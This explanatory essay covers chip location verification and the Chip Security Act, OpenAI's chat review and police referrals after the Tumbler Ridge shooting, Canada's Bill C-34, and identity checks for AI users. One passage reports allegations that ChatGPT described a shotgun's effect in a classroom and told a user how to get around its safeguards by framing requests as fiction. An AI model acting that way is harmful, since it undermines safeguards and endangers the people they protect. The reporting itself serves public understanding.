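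Suppose an exporter has a license to send a chip to Johor, in Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a chip there could not reply over fiber in under 26 milliseconds. Officials would know that the chip was not in China without learning which building it was in. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Vietnam. Parts of China are less than 200 km from Hanoi, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds. Officials can also narrow down the possible locations by finding where the circles around several landmarks overlap. Research cited by AI Frontiers found that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and operators could rent existing servers for this.

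A smuggler can hide a chip's location by delaying its reply, but cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. If a computer in Singapore forwarded the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the message would still have to travel there and back, so the reply would arrive too late to make the chip seem to be in Singapore. Slowing the reply further would only enlarge the circle in which the chip could be. No place on Earth is more than about 20,000 km from any other, so a reply that takes 200 milliseconds could come from anywhere.

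Officials still have to interpret slow or missing replies, which could result from smuggling but also from a broken cable, a strict firewall or a customer who keeps its computers off the internet. The method works well for clearing chips that reply quickly. Slow or missing replies give investigators a reason to look further, and they may still have to send someone to check in person.

Copying a chip's secret key would defeat the check. A smuggler could load the copy onto an ordinary computer near the landmark, which would respond promptly with a valid signature while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. The response time would then reflect the computer's location instead of the chip's. James Petrie, a hardware specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting one would take highly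 specialized tools. If every chip has its own key, each extraction would let a smuggler hide only one chip, which might not be worth the effort. A software flaw that let people copy keys from many chips at once would be far more serious.

GPS is easier to fool than delay-based checks, and its signals often can't get through data center walls. Delay-based checks also need little new equipment, because the chips can already communicate. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thought Nvidia could add them through an update without much work. Dorsey (2026) reported in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that people had already demonstrated the method on H100s.

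A location check would not detect a Chinese company that legally rented the chips in Johor over the internet. Identity checks on cloud customers address that problem.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). The House version (U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to fit advanced AI chips with location verification. License holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The bill would also have let the department keep a record of where each exported chip was and who was using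 it.

Beyond location checks, this first version would have required the department to spend up to a year studying further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The department would then have had two years to require whichever ones it judged appropriate. It was to "prioritize confidentiality" when imposing them, but the text had no similar instruction for the location records and did not rule out a shutdown switch.

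A revised draft dated August 29, 2025, doubled the time for location verification to one year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The May version required the chip to be "outfitted" with a security mechanism, while the August version required only that the mechanism secure the chip and permit location verification. The new wording leaves room for measures such as inspections, which can secure a chip but cannot be built into it.

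In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that explicitly allows periodic audits at the buyer's site. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the bill lists audits and timed signals among about four acceptable mechanisms, and the Commerce Department decides which to use. This version also narrowed the aim, requiring companies to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had gone illegally to "destinations of concern", which takes less information than knowing where every chip is. The department would have a year to impose this requirement, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

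Audits avoid most of the technical objections because they add nothing to the chip. They can also work fairly well without checking every machine. If 5 percent of the chips in a large data center were missing, an inspector who looked for 60 randomly chosen chips would find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. But Rehman, who acknowledged having no legal training, noticed that the text specifies "periodic" audits, not surprise ones. Operators who know the date can arrange for the right chips to be there. Audits also require staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has few to spare.

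*The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, quotes a clause from the later text. Under the clause, the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch shuts a chip down, and geofencing stops or slows it outside an approved area. The clause does not ban these mechanisms, although the lobbying group describes it as an explicit ban. Under this wording, a chipmaker could still install one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

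Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks' office in July 2026, reported that the main package of amendments to the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). As of early December, the Act had not become law.

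### Nvidia's changing account of feasibility

By May 2025, Nvidia had acknowledged that a system to transmit limited data, including location, would be technically feasible. In December 2025 it was testing software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly from communication delays (Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*). That month it also announced Fleet Intelligence, a product that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers.

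The industry remained doubtful in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On November 12, MIT Technology Review published a different account from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act. He said that when the subject came up in private, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

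Foster wants the bill to pass, and an unrecorded remark is weak evidence. But three weeks later, Huang told the Senate much the same thing in public. He testified that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but said no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

These statements may be easier to reconcile than they look. A tool for honest customers to locate their chips does not have to resist deception, but one required by law would have to work against smugglers, who could block the software, delay its replies or try to extract the key. Nvidia has shown that it can measure location, but nobody has published a test in which skilled attackers spent months trying to fool a deployed system. Such a test would settle much of the argument about feasibility.

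The Senate hearing also showed how better records might help Nvidia. Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending Nvidia's chips to China. Huang testified that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and promised to keep investigating. Frequent location checks from the day of delivery could have helped show whether the company was diverting chips, unless somebody had tampered with the checks.

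### Security, later expansion and foreign trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says its warning about attackers also applies to allied countries that use American chips. Burga replies that a delay-based check gives no access to the data on a chip and does not reveal the chip's exact position. Both can be right, because a function that only signs random numbers needs no access to customers' files, but engineers can still make mistakes in the code that receives those numbers. The May 2025 bill required a study of new vulnerabilities in the later mechanisms but not in location verification, which it required within 180 days. Independent testers could look for weaknesses in the firmware before the government requires it, and the one-year deadline in the newer drafts leaves a little more time for that.

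A stolen location key can only help someone lie about where a chip is. Critics often compare location verification with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, but this exaggerates what a thief could do, because Clipper's keys could unlock conversations. The danger would be greater if the chip used the same key for other purposes, such as proving to a hospital that its rented server was secure, because a thief could then impersonate that server.

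The Clipper chip is a better warning about cheating, because Matt Blaze showed that its access blocks could be faked. Location checks also depend on a device held by the person it may incriminate. Their advantage over Clipper is that a signal from Shenzhen cannot travel faster than light, so a smuggler has to attack the chip's key instead.

Opponents also worry that later laws or rules would require shutdown switches or extend tracking to personal computers. The May 2025 text gave some basis for both concerns. It required officials to study ways to change how smuggled chips function, and it covered chips by export category, which since 2023 had included an Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 4090. The requirement applied only to exported chips, so cards sold within the United States would have been exempt, but a manufacturer might find it cheaper to install the same firmware in every card.

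Supporters point to the clause about shutdown switches, which limits what officials could demand under this Act but not under a later one. Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review of plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Warnings about later expansion are often speculative, but Foster announced this plan before the original bill had passed. Congress would still have to vote for the stricter bill.

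The Semiconductor Industry Association has also complained that a rushed requirement "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", as NBC News reported. Foreign buyers might choose Chinese chips if they thought the US government could track American ones. China has encouraged that suspicion. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later the Chinese government denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

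Buyers who want the fastest chips have few alternatives at present. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, cites a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese competitor. Supporters also expect verification to increase exports. The US government hesitates to allow large sales to countries where smugglers operate, and a buyer who could show that its chips had not been moved might be allowed to buy more. This argument appears in the opening section of the May 2025 bill, which called for officials to recommend looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

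Nobody can know which effect would be larger before the rule exists, because the answer depends on sales. Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, argued that the bill's enforcement provisions might fail to stop smuggling and might also hurt American chipmakers, but proposed rewriting them rather than rejecting the whole idea.

### Who is objecting

The language of this dispute comes from digital-rights campaigns, but EFF, the ACLU, CDT and EPIC have not led the opposition. The most prominent objectors are Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Chinese government. The supporters are members of Congress who want to restrict China, groups worried about catastrophic AI risks and some technology companies. At least one of those companies has a commercial interest in the bill, since GeoComply, which signed a June 2026 letter supporting it, sells location verification.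 The Trump administration also told officials in its AI plan to explore the idea, according to the CAIS Action Fund.

Nvidia earns money on chips that middlemen later smuggle, so it might oppose even a perfectly secure location verification system. That doesn't make its objection wrong. A new flaw in AI chips would endanger customers no matter who warned about it. But if outside engineers confirmed the claimed flaw, that would be better evidence of a threat to privacy than Nvidia's slogan. China's complaint deserves similar caution, because the measure exists to stop China from getting the chips.

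An audit or a rough location check seems to do little harm to individuals' privacy. A record that a Malaysian company's servers are still in Malaysia identifies no one who uses them. Such records might still reveal sensitive sites, and they would become more personal if officials treated everyone who rented time on a chip as its "current end-user", a term in the May 2025 text. A rule limiting the record to the buyer and the country would remove most of that danger.

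### Chips that monitor or limit computation

Location verification is the mildest of several proposals for controlling AI through hardware, and people often confuse them. Another, workload verification, would let inspectors check what customers had done with their chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed that chips in data centers occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training. A developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could take a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints matched those records. Inspectors could then detect a large undeclared run.

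Shavit intended the scheme to keep models and data confidential and to leave consumer devices alone, but inspectors would still learn something about what people were computing, which they cannot learn from a timed reply. A government can use location checks to keep chips out of China, whereas workload checks could help it enforce a treaty or law limiting dangerous training anywhere, including at home. Safety groups that want such limits would have a reason to support this hardware even if smuggling stopped.

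Geofencing and operating licenses would go further than location checks, because they would let someone stop a chip from working. Under Foster's plan, a system would verify a chip's license before the chip could connect. A chip that ended up in Shenzhen might then be useless even if nobody went to find it. Location checks alone would leave that work to an overstretched enforcement agency.

But whoever issued the licenses could also refuse one to a newspaper or a foreign hospital, and an attacker who got into the licensing system might shut down many data centers at once. Better engineering could make such an attack less likely, but it wouldn't settle who should be able to refuse a license or whether a court should have to approve the refusal first.

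## AI companies reading chats and informing the police, 2025 to 2026

A record of someone's chatbot conversations can reveal much more about them than a record of a chip's location, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its staff read some of these conversations and may pass them to the police, and many users objected. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting six months later, critics instead complained that OpenAI had known about a dangerous user and had not told the police.

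### Why the company can read a chat

A mainstream chatbot needs readable text to write its replies, whereas WhatsApp only has to deliver messages. The chatbot company can therefore read what users type. It usually stores the conversation too, which lets users return to it on another device.

Searching chatbot conversations doesn't require weakening encryption or putting a scanner on people's phones, so the main technical objections to scanning private messages don't apply. The remaining objections concern how often the searches are wrong, who reads the results and what they do with them.

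### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* was mostly about mental health and covered reports to the police in one paragraph. Automated systems detected users who seemed to be planning to harm others. A small team read their conversations and could ban the users. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company might tell the police. Futurism reported that the disclosure left people "incensed".

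OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, gave a fuller description. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and other tools to detect warning signs in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban, but the description mentions no way to contest a referral to the police.

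The new rules are looser about what counts as imminent, so reviewers may now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. The company also looks for danger that appears only over a long conversation or across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gave more detail in May about detecting subtle or evolving cues. This approach should catch some people whose individual messages look harmless, but it requires the company to connect what a user wrote on different days, which is more intrusive than judging one message at a time.

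OpenAI treats suicide and self-harm differently. In August 2025 it was not referring these cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. There were also too many cases for the police to visit more than a small fraction of the people involved. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

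In September 2025 Sam Altman announced an exception for users under 18. If one of them was thinking about suicide, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may now be alerted to possible acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact for similar alerts. Contacting a relative is less intrusive than sending the police, except when the relative is contributing to the user's distress.

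### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google had published less specific rules by late 2025. Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose personal data if it judged this necessary to protect someone's health or safety. The policy did not require the danger to be imminent, and it did not exclude self-harm. Google's privacy policy similarly allowed disclosure to protect the public from harm. Its separate policy on government requests allowed it to give an agency information to prevent death or serious physical harm, in cases such as school shootings and suicide prevention. That policy covers requests from agencies, so it gives little idea of when Google would contact the police on its own initiative.

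The companies also differed in how long they kept chats. Anthropic normally deleted a conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, but it could keep chats that broke its rules for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it could keep those chats for up to five years. Human reviewers read a sample of conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google separated the sampled conversations from users' accounts and kept them for up to three years, even if users deleted the originals. It advised people not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

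OpenAI's rules were the most detailed of the three, which made them the easiest to criticize. A broad permission to disclose gives a company more freedom and makes its actions harder for users to predict.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted by Bond. Over several days, the user, then 17, had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, and company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account.

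According to Michigan Public, one lawsuit alleges that the company's safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that management chose only to close the account. British Columbia's lawsuit makes a similar claim and alleges that Altman was among those who overruled the team. No court had ruled on these claims by early December 2026.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed this account. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and that it then gave the account to the police.

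On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended, and killed an education assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 before shooting herself. Another 27 people were injured, two of them by gunfire.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the earlier ban later that month. Canadian ministers met OpenAI staff on February 24 and called the meeting disappointing. Two days later, OpenAI promised stronger rules for contacting the police and a direct point of contact for Canadian police forces, according to The Canadian Press (2026). Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that if OpenAI came across the first account now, it would report it to the police, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. When Altman apologized in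 April, David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW).

It is harder than the public argument suggests to judge whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, most recently that spring, and at some point in the previous two years they had seized guns there and later returned them. In February the police said they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing reported in November alleges that they had returned a gun the attacker later used. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to keep the guns, or they might have just added it to the earlier warnings on file.

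The case is also difficult for any rule based on imminence, because the attack came eight months after the ban. American prosecutors allege that the attacker discussed preparations with a man on Discord, a chat service, between November 2025 and the day of the shooting. They have charged him with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he knew of the plan and did not tell the police. If that account is right, the danger in June was real but probably not imminent in the ordinary sense. A reporting threshold low enough to cover her then would also cover many people who write about violence and never hurt anyone. OpenAI could still have reasonably justified reporting her, since its staff had already read the conversations and some staff were alarmed.

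Attention shifted to the chatbot's replies in September, when Mother Jones published alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine also wrote that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting requests as fiction, but the magazine did not describe its sources. If the exchanges are genuine, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by fixing the model, without anyone having to inform on a user.

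In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for its policies and the details of the dead attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to hand over the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner wants to know whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including in replies that might influence behavior.

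### Demands for a duty to report

OpenAI had no legal duty to inform the police in 2025. Canada's federal privacy law only permits a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Supporters of a duty to report object that this leaves the decision to a business with reasons not to report. Reporting takes staff and attracts publicity, and until the lawsuits began, companies faced almost no consequences for not reporting. A legal duty could set the same reporting threshold for every company and protect those that report in good faith.

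The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. According to the government's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of a chatbot communicating harmful content or behaving harmfully, and take emergency measures in a crisis. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group that opposes the bill, went through its clauses in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*. Under section 51, a chatbot service would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, and refer the user to a suitable crisis service. Section 58 would make companies disclose any criteria they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, though a company could apparently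 comply by disclosing that it has none.

Neilson nevertheless expects more reports. A company cannot interrupt every dangerous conversation without checking the harmless ones too, and it could face a penalty of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking the law. He thinks companies will send doubtful cases to the police to be safe, giving the police private messages they would otherwise need a judge's approval to obtain.

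Banking supports part of this prediction. American financial firms face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions and almost none for reporting too many, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. Section 58 is weaker than the banking rules because it requires only disclosure. Section 51 puts more pressure on companies to monitor chats, but a company could comply automatically by having the model stop and display a crisis number, without any employee reading the chat.

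British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had asked for (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). In September she also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but thought its effect would depend on details still to come (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

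Many of those details are missing. Geist, who testified to a parliamentary committee on December 1, supports the duty to act responsibly, but he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later. The cabinet would make 19 of them and the commission, which does not exist yet, would make the other 31. The government's legal statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill could affect. Canadian law allows reasonable limits on rights, so the bill could limit them without violating them.

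A narrower duty would apply only after a company's reviewers had concluded that a user was dangerous. It would not require companies to read more conversations, and it might have covered the June 2025 account if it had depended on the reviewers' judgment rather than the executives'. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing less, a gap that also exists in American law on child abuse images.

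### The privacy commissioners' findings

On May 6, 2026, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a joint investigation into how OpenAI built ChatGPT. The investigation covered the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not examine referrals to the police, but some findings affect what users can be said to have agreed to.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) accepts that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to use people's chats to improve its models. Three of the four investigating offices found that OpenAI should have asked for express consent, because many early users did not realize their conversations might train a model or be read by human trainers. Quebec's commissioner found that OpenAI had adequately informed account holders but not people using the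 free website. All four found that the company had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information.

OpenAI disputed most of the findings but promised changes, including a warning to logged-out ChatGPT users, before they type anything, that people may review their chats and that they should not share sensitive information. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved because of these promises. Quebec still considered the consent and retention problems unresolved, and British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the personal data it had collected from the web.

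A warning gives people a limited choice. Someone who needs to talk about an abusive partner at two in the morning may read it and type the message anyway. The warning is also about review and training, so a user could easily miss that the police may eventually see the conversation.

### What the published counts leave out

The clearest figures concern child abuse. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for child abuse material reports, in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. ChatGPT gained many users in that time and OpenAI expanded its checks, so the rise doesn't show that abuse grew by the same amount. OpenAI also publishes counts of government demands for user data.

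Neither series shows how often the company approaches the police on its own initiative about planned violence. The April 2026 description of the process omits the number of conversations flagged, read or referred, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of flags reviewers dismiss. Conversations about planned attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector will probably flag mostly innocent people, as with message scanning. Human review should remove many of those errors, but outsiders cannot tell how many remain.

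Police outcomes would not fully answer the question either. If officers visit someone after a report and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or may have frightened someone who was only writing fiction. Researchers could learn more from what officers found. A list of targets and a loaded rifle would be good evidence that the referral was right, while a half-written thriller would suggest it was wrong. Companies could publish the number of referrals and police forces could record these findings without naming anybody, which would give both sides figures they could use.

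### Whether monitoring deters lawful use

Civil-liberties groups also worry that people avoid some conversations because they fear who might read them. The best-known evidence is legal scholar Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet use the NSA was monitoring.

Penney chose 48 English-language terrorism-related articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had drawn up for monitoring social media. He added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted one trend to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. After the leaks, views fell suddenly by nearly 30 percent, and an earlier upward trend turned downward. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same drop.

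Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is lawful, so most of the readers who stayed away were probably doing nothing wrong. But Penney had only total views, and could not tell who they were or why they stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing that April had also increased interest in terrorism, so part of the fall may have been interest returning to normal. The comparison articles help account for general changes in Wikipedia's traffic, but are less useful for a news event that mainly affected the terrorism articles.

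Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches. They compared searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks, and searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The effect is more likely to be real because the two studies used different data, although both depend on the same event.

This finding may not fully apply to chatbots, because Penney studied secret monitoring by a government, whereas OpenAI is a company that refers a small number of cases. On the other hand, a chatbot conversation is usually more personal than an encyclopedia page, and the user is often logged in. ChatGPT kept growing after August 2025, but total use can grow even if conversations about suicidal thoughts or extremist politics decline. OpenAI could check for such a decline by comparing how often people raised these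 subjects before and after its disclosure, but outside researchers can't do so without the company's data.

Deterring people from confiding in chatbots might also make people less safe. Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts might see a crisis number or calm down. If fear of a police visit keeps that person silent, the company can neither help them nor report them.

### Warrants, retention and confidentiality

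Police generally need a warrant to get the contents of someone's email from an American provider, which requires a judge to find probable cause. EFF argued in December 2025 that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection. It also wanted companies to fight bulk demands, such as an order to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about a given subject, and to publish how many demands they receive. EPIC has taken a similar view of records held by companies. Both groups filed briefs in *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records.

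A warrant rule would not have affected the decision in the Tumbler Ridge case, because it limits what the police can demand. American law lets communications providers hand over messages voluntarily if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Most people on the civil-liberties side accept some exception for real emergencies, but they worry that a company's "flexible" criteria could make it routine for the police to get chats without a judge's approval. People on the safety side reply that the police cannot get a warrant for a user they have never heard of, so the company has to provide some information first.

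How long companies keep chats affects both arguments. EPIC has long supported data minimization, the principle that a company should collect and keep only what it needs to provide a service. A deleted chat cannot be leaked or used by a future government. But if OpenAI had deleted everything about the June 2025 account within 30 days, neither the police nor the families' lawyers could later have learned what it contained, and the second account would have been even harder to spot. Keeping flagged chats longer than others, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable compromise if few innocent conversations are flagged.

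Users also cannot count on a company's promise to delete their chats. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts and lasted until late September. The suit was civil, and almost none of the affected users were involved in it.

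Courts have not granted conversations with AI the legal privilege that protects talks with a lawyer, although Altman would like them to. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy had warned that the company might disclose data to the authorities.

Privilege would still allow some reporting. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. In 1999 Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what an accused man had told him to help prepare his defense, including a plan to kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a threat of death or serious injury, and imminent danger. It added that a danger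 could be imminent without a fixed date if it created a sense of urgency.

That test might suit chatbot companies better than either a promise of complete secrecy or a duty to report anything suspicious. It would be harder for them to apply, because a psychiatrist can examine and question a patient, while a reviewer has to guess whether a stranger's messages are fiction. Therapists also do not search millions of people's conversations to find the few who are dangerous, and someone who objects to that search will still object even if every resulting police report is justified.

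## Identity and age checks for AI users, 2025 to 2026

After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account, the attacker opened a second one. The ban would have been harder to evade if OpenAI had required proof of identity and allowed each person only one account. With an age check, OpenAI would instead have learned that the user was 17.

Public arguments often mix up two purposes of these checks, stopping dangerous misuse and protecting children. To stop dangerous misuse, a company has to know who a user is, whether they have a good reason for the request, and whether it has banned them before. An age check does little to help, because most capable attackers are adults and would pass it. To protect children, a company only has to know whether a user is under 18, not who they are.

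Checks meant to protect children can also be useful at a higher error rate than checks meant to prevent attacks. A check that keeps 90 percent of 12-year-olds away from a harmful chatbot has protected most of them, but if a check stops 90 percent of people planning serious attacks, the remaining 10 percent probably include the most skilled.

### Proving age, estimating age and proving identity

In an identity check, software compares a selfie with the photo on a document, and the company receives the user's name, date of birth and often the document number. A user can also prove their age with a document without showing it to the company that runs the chatbot, because an outside checker can read the date of birth and report only that the user is an adult. Age estimation needs no document, since software estimates the user's age from their face or from how they use their account, but the estimate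 may be wrong.

Anthropic checks users' ages and identities through different contractors, and the identity checks leave a much fuller record. Claude is for adults only, and if Anthropic suspects that a user is a child, it disables the account and offers an age check by the company Yoti. The user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an identity document or use Yoti's app. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

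In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as the times of day they are active. It applies stricter settings to users it believes are minors, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age through an outside service. When Sam Altman announced the plan in September 2025, he conceded that asking some adults for identification compromised their privacy, but he thought protecting teenagers was worth it.

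### OpenAI's checks on developers and security researchers

OpenAI's checks against misuse began with businesses and software developers. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, which gave customers access to its more advanced models if someone supplied a government identity document (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025)). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, also allow OpenAI to ask for a selfie, business records and a description of the customer's intended use. Each person can verify only one account or organization. Customers who fail keep their existing access, but OpenAI will not explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot override them.

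A second program gives vetted users models that refuse less. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who has to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Safeguards that block the attacker also block the programmer, so OpenAI decided to consider who is asking as well as the request.

By August 2026 this program, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, software screened requests and the model itself was trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removed much of the screening but left the training in place. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws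 into a working attack. Sol completed 1.5 percent for ordinary users and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent.

OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that attackers could use to gain extra privileges in the core of one popular operating system. It therefore matters a great deal who gets into the Red tier.

In addition to checking identity, OpenAI monitors use, restricts the approved purposes and makes users sign legal declarations. Individuals have to sign in with a physical security key, so that no one can take over a vetted account with a stolen password alone. Under later guidance, OpenAI refuses anyone whose documents show that they are under 18. According to the same guidance, a technical error in verification led OpenAI to remove Daybreak Blue access from some individuals, who had to apply again with no guarantee of getting it back.

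### Vetting at Anthropic and in biology

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, revised in October 2026, has three tiers. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, called Defense Access. The middle tier is for organizations that simulate attacks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Some organizations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others keep the data on systems they control.

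Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. The precaution is sensible, but it can count against an honest researcher because of the government she lives under. A researcher who protects dissidents in an authoritarian country may find it hardest to qualify, and may have the best reason not to put her name on a list.

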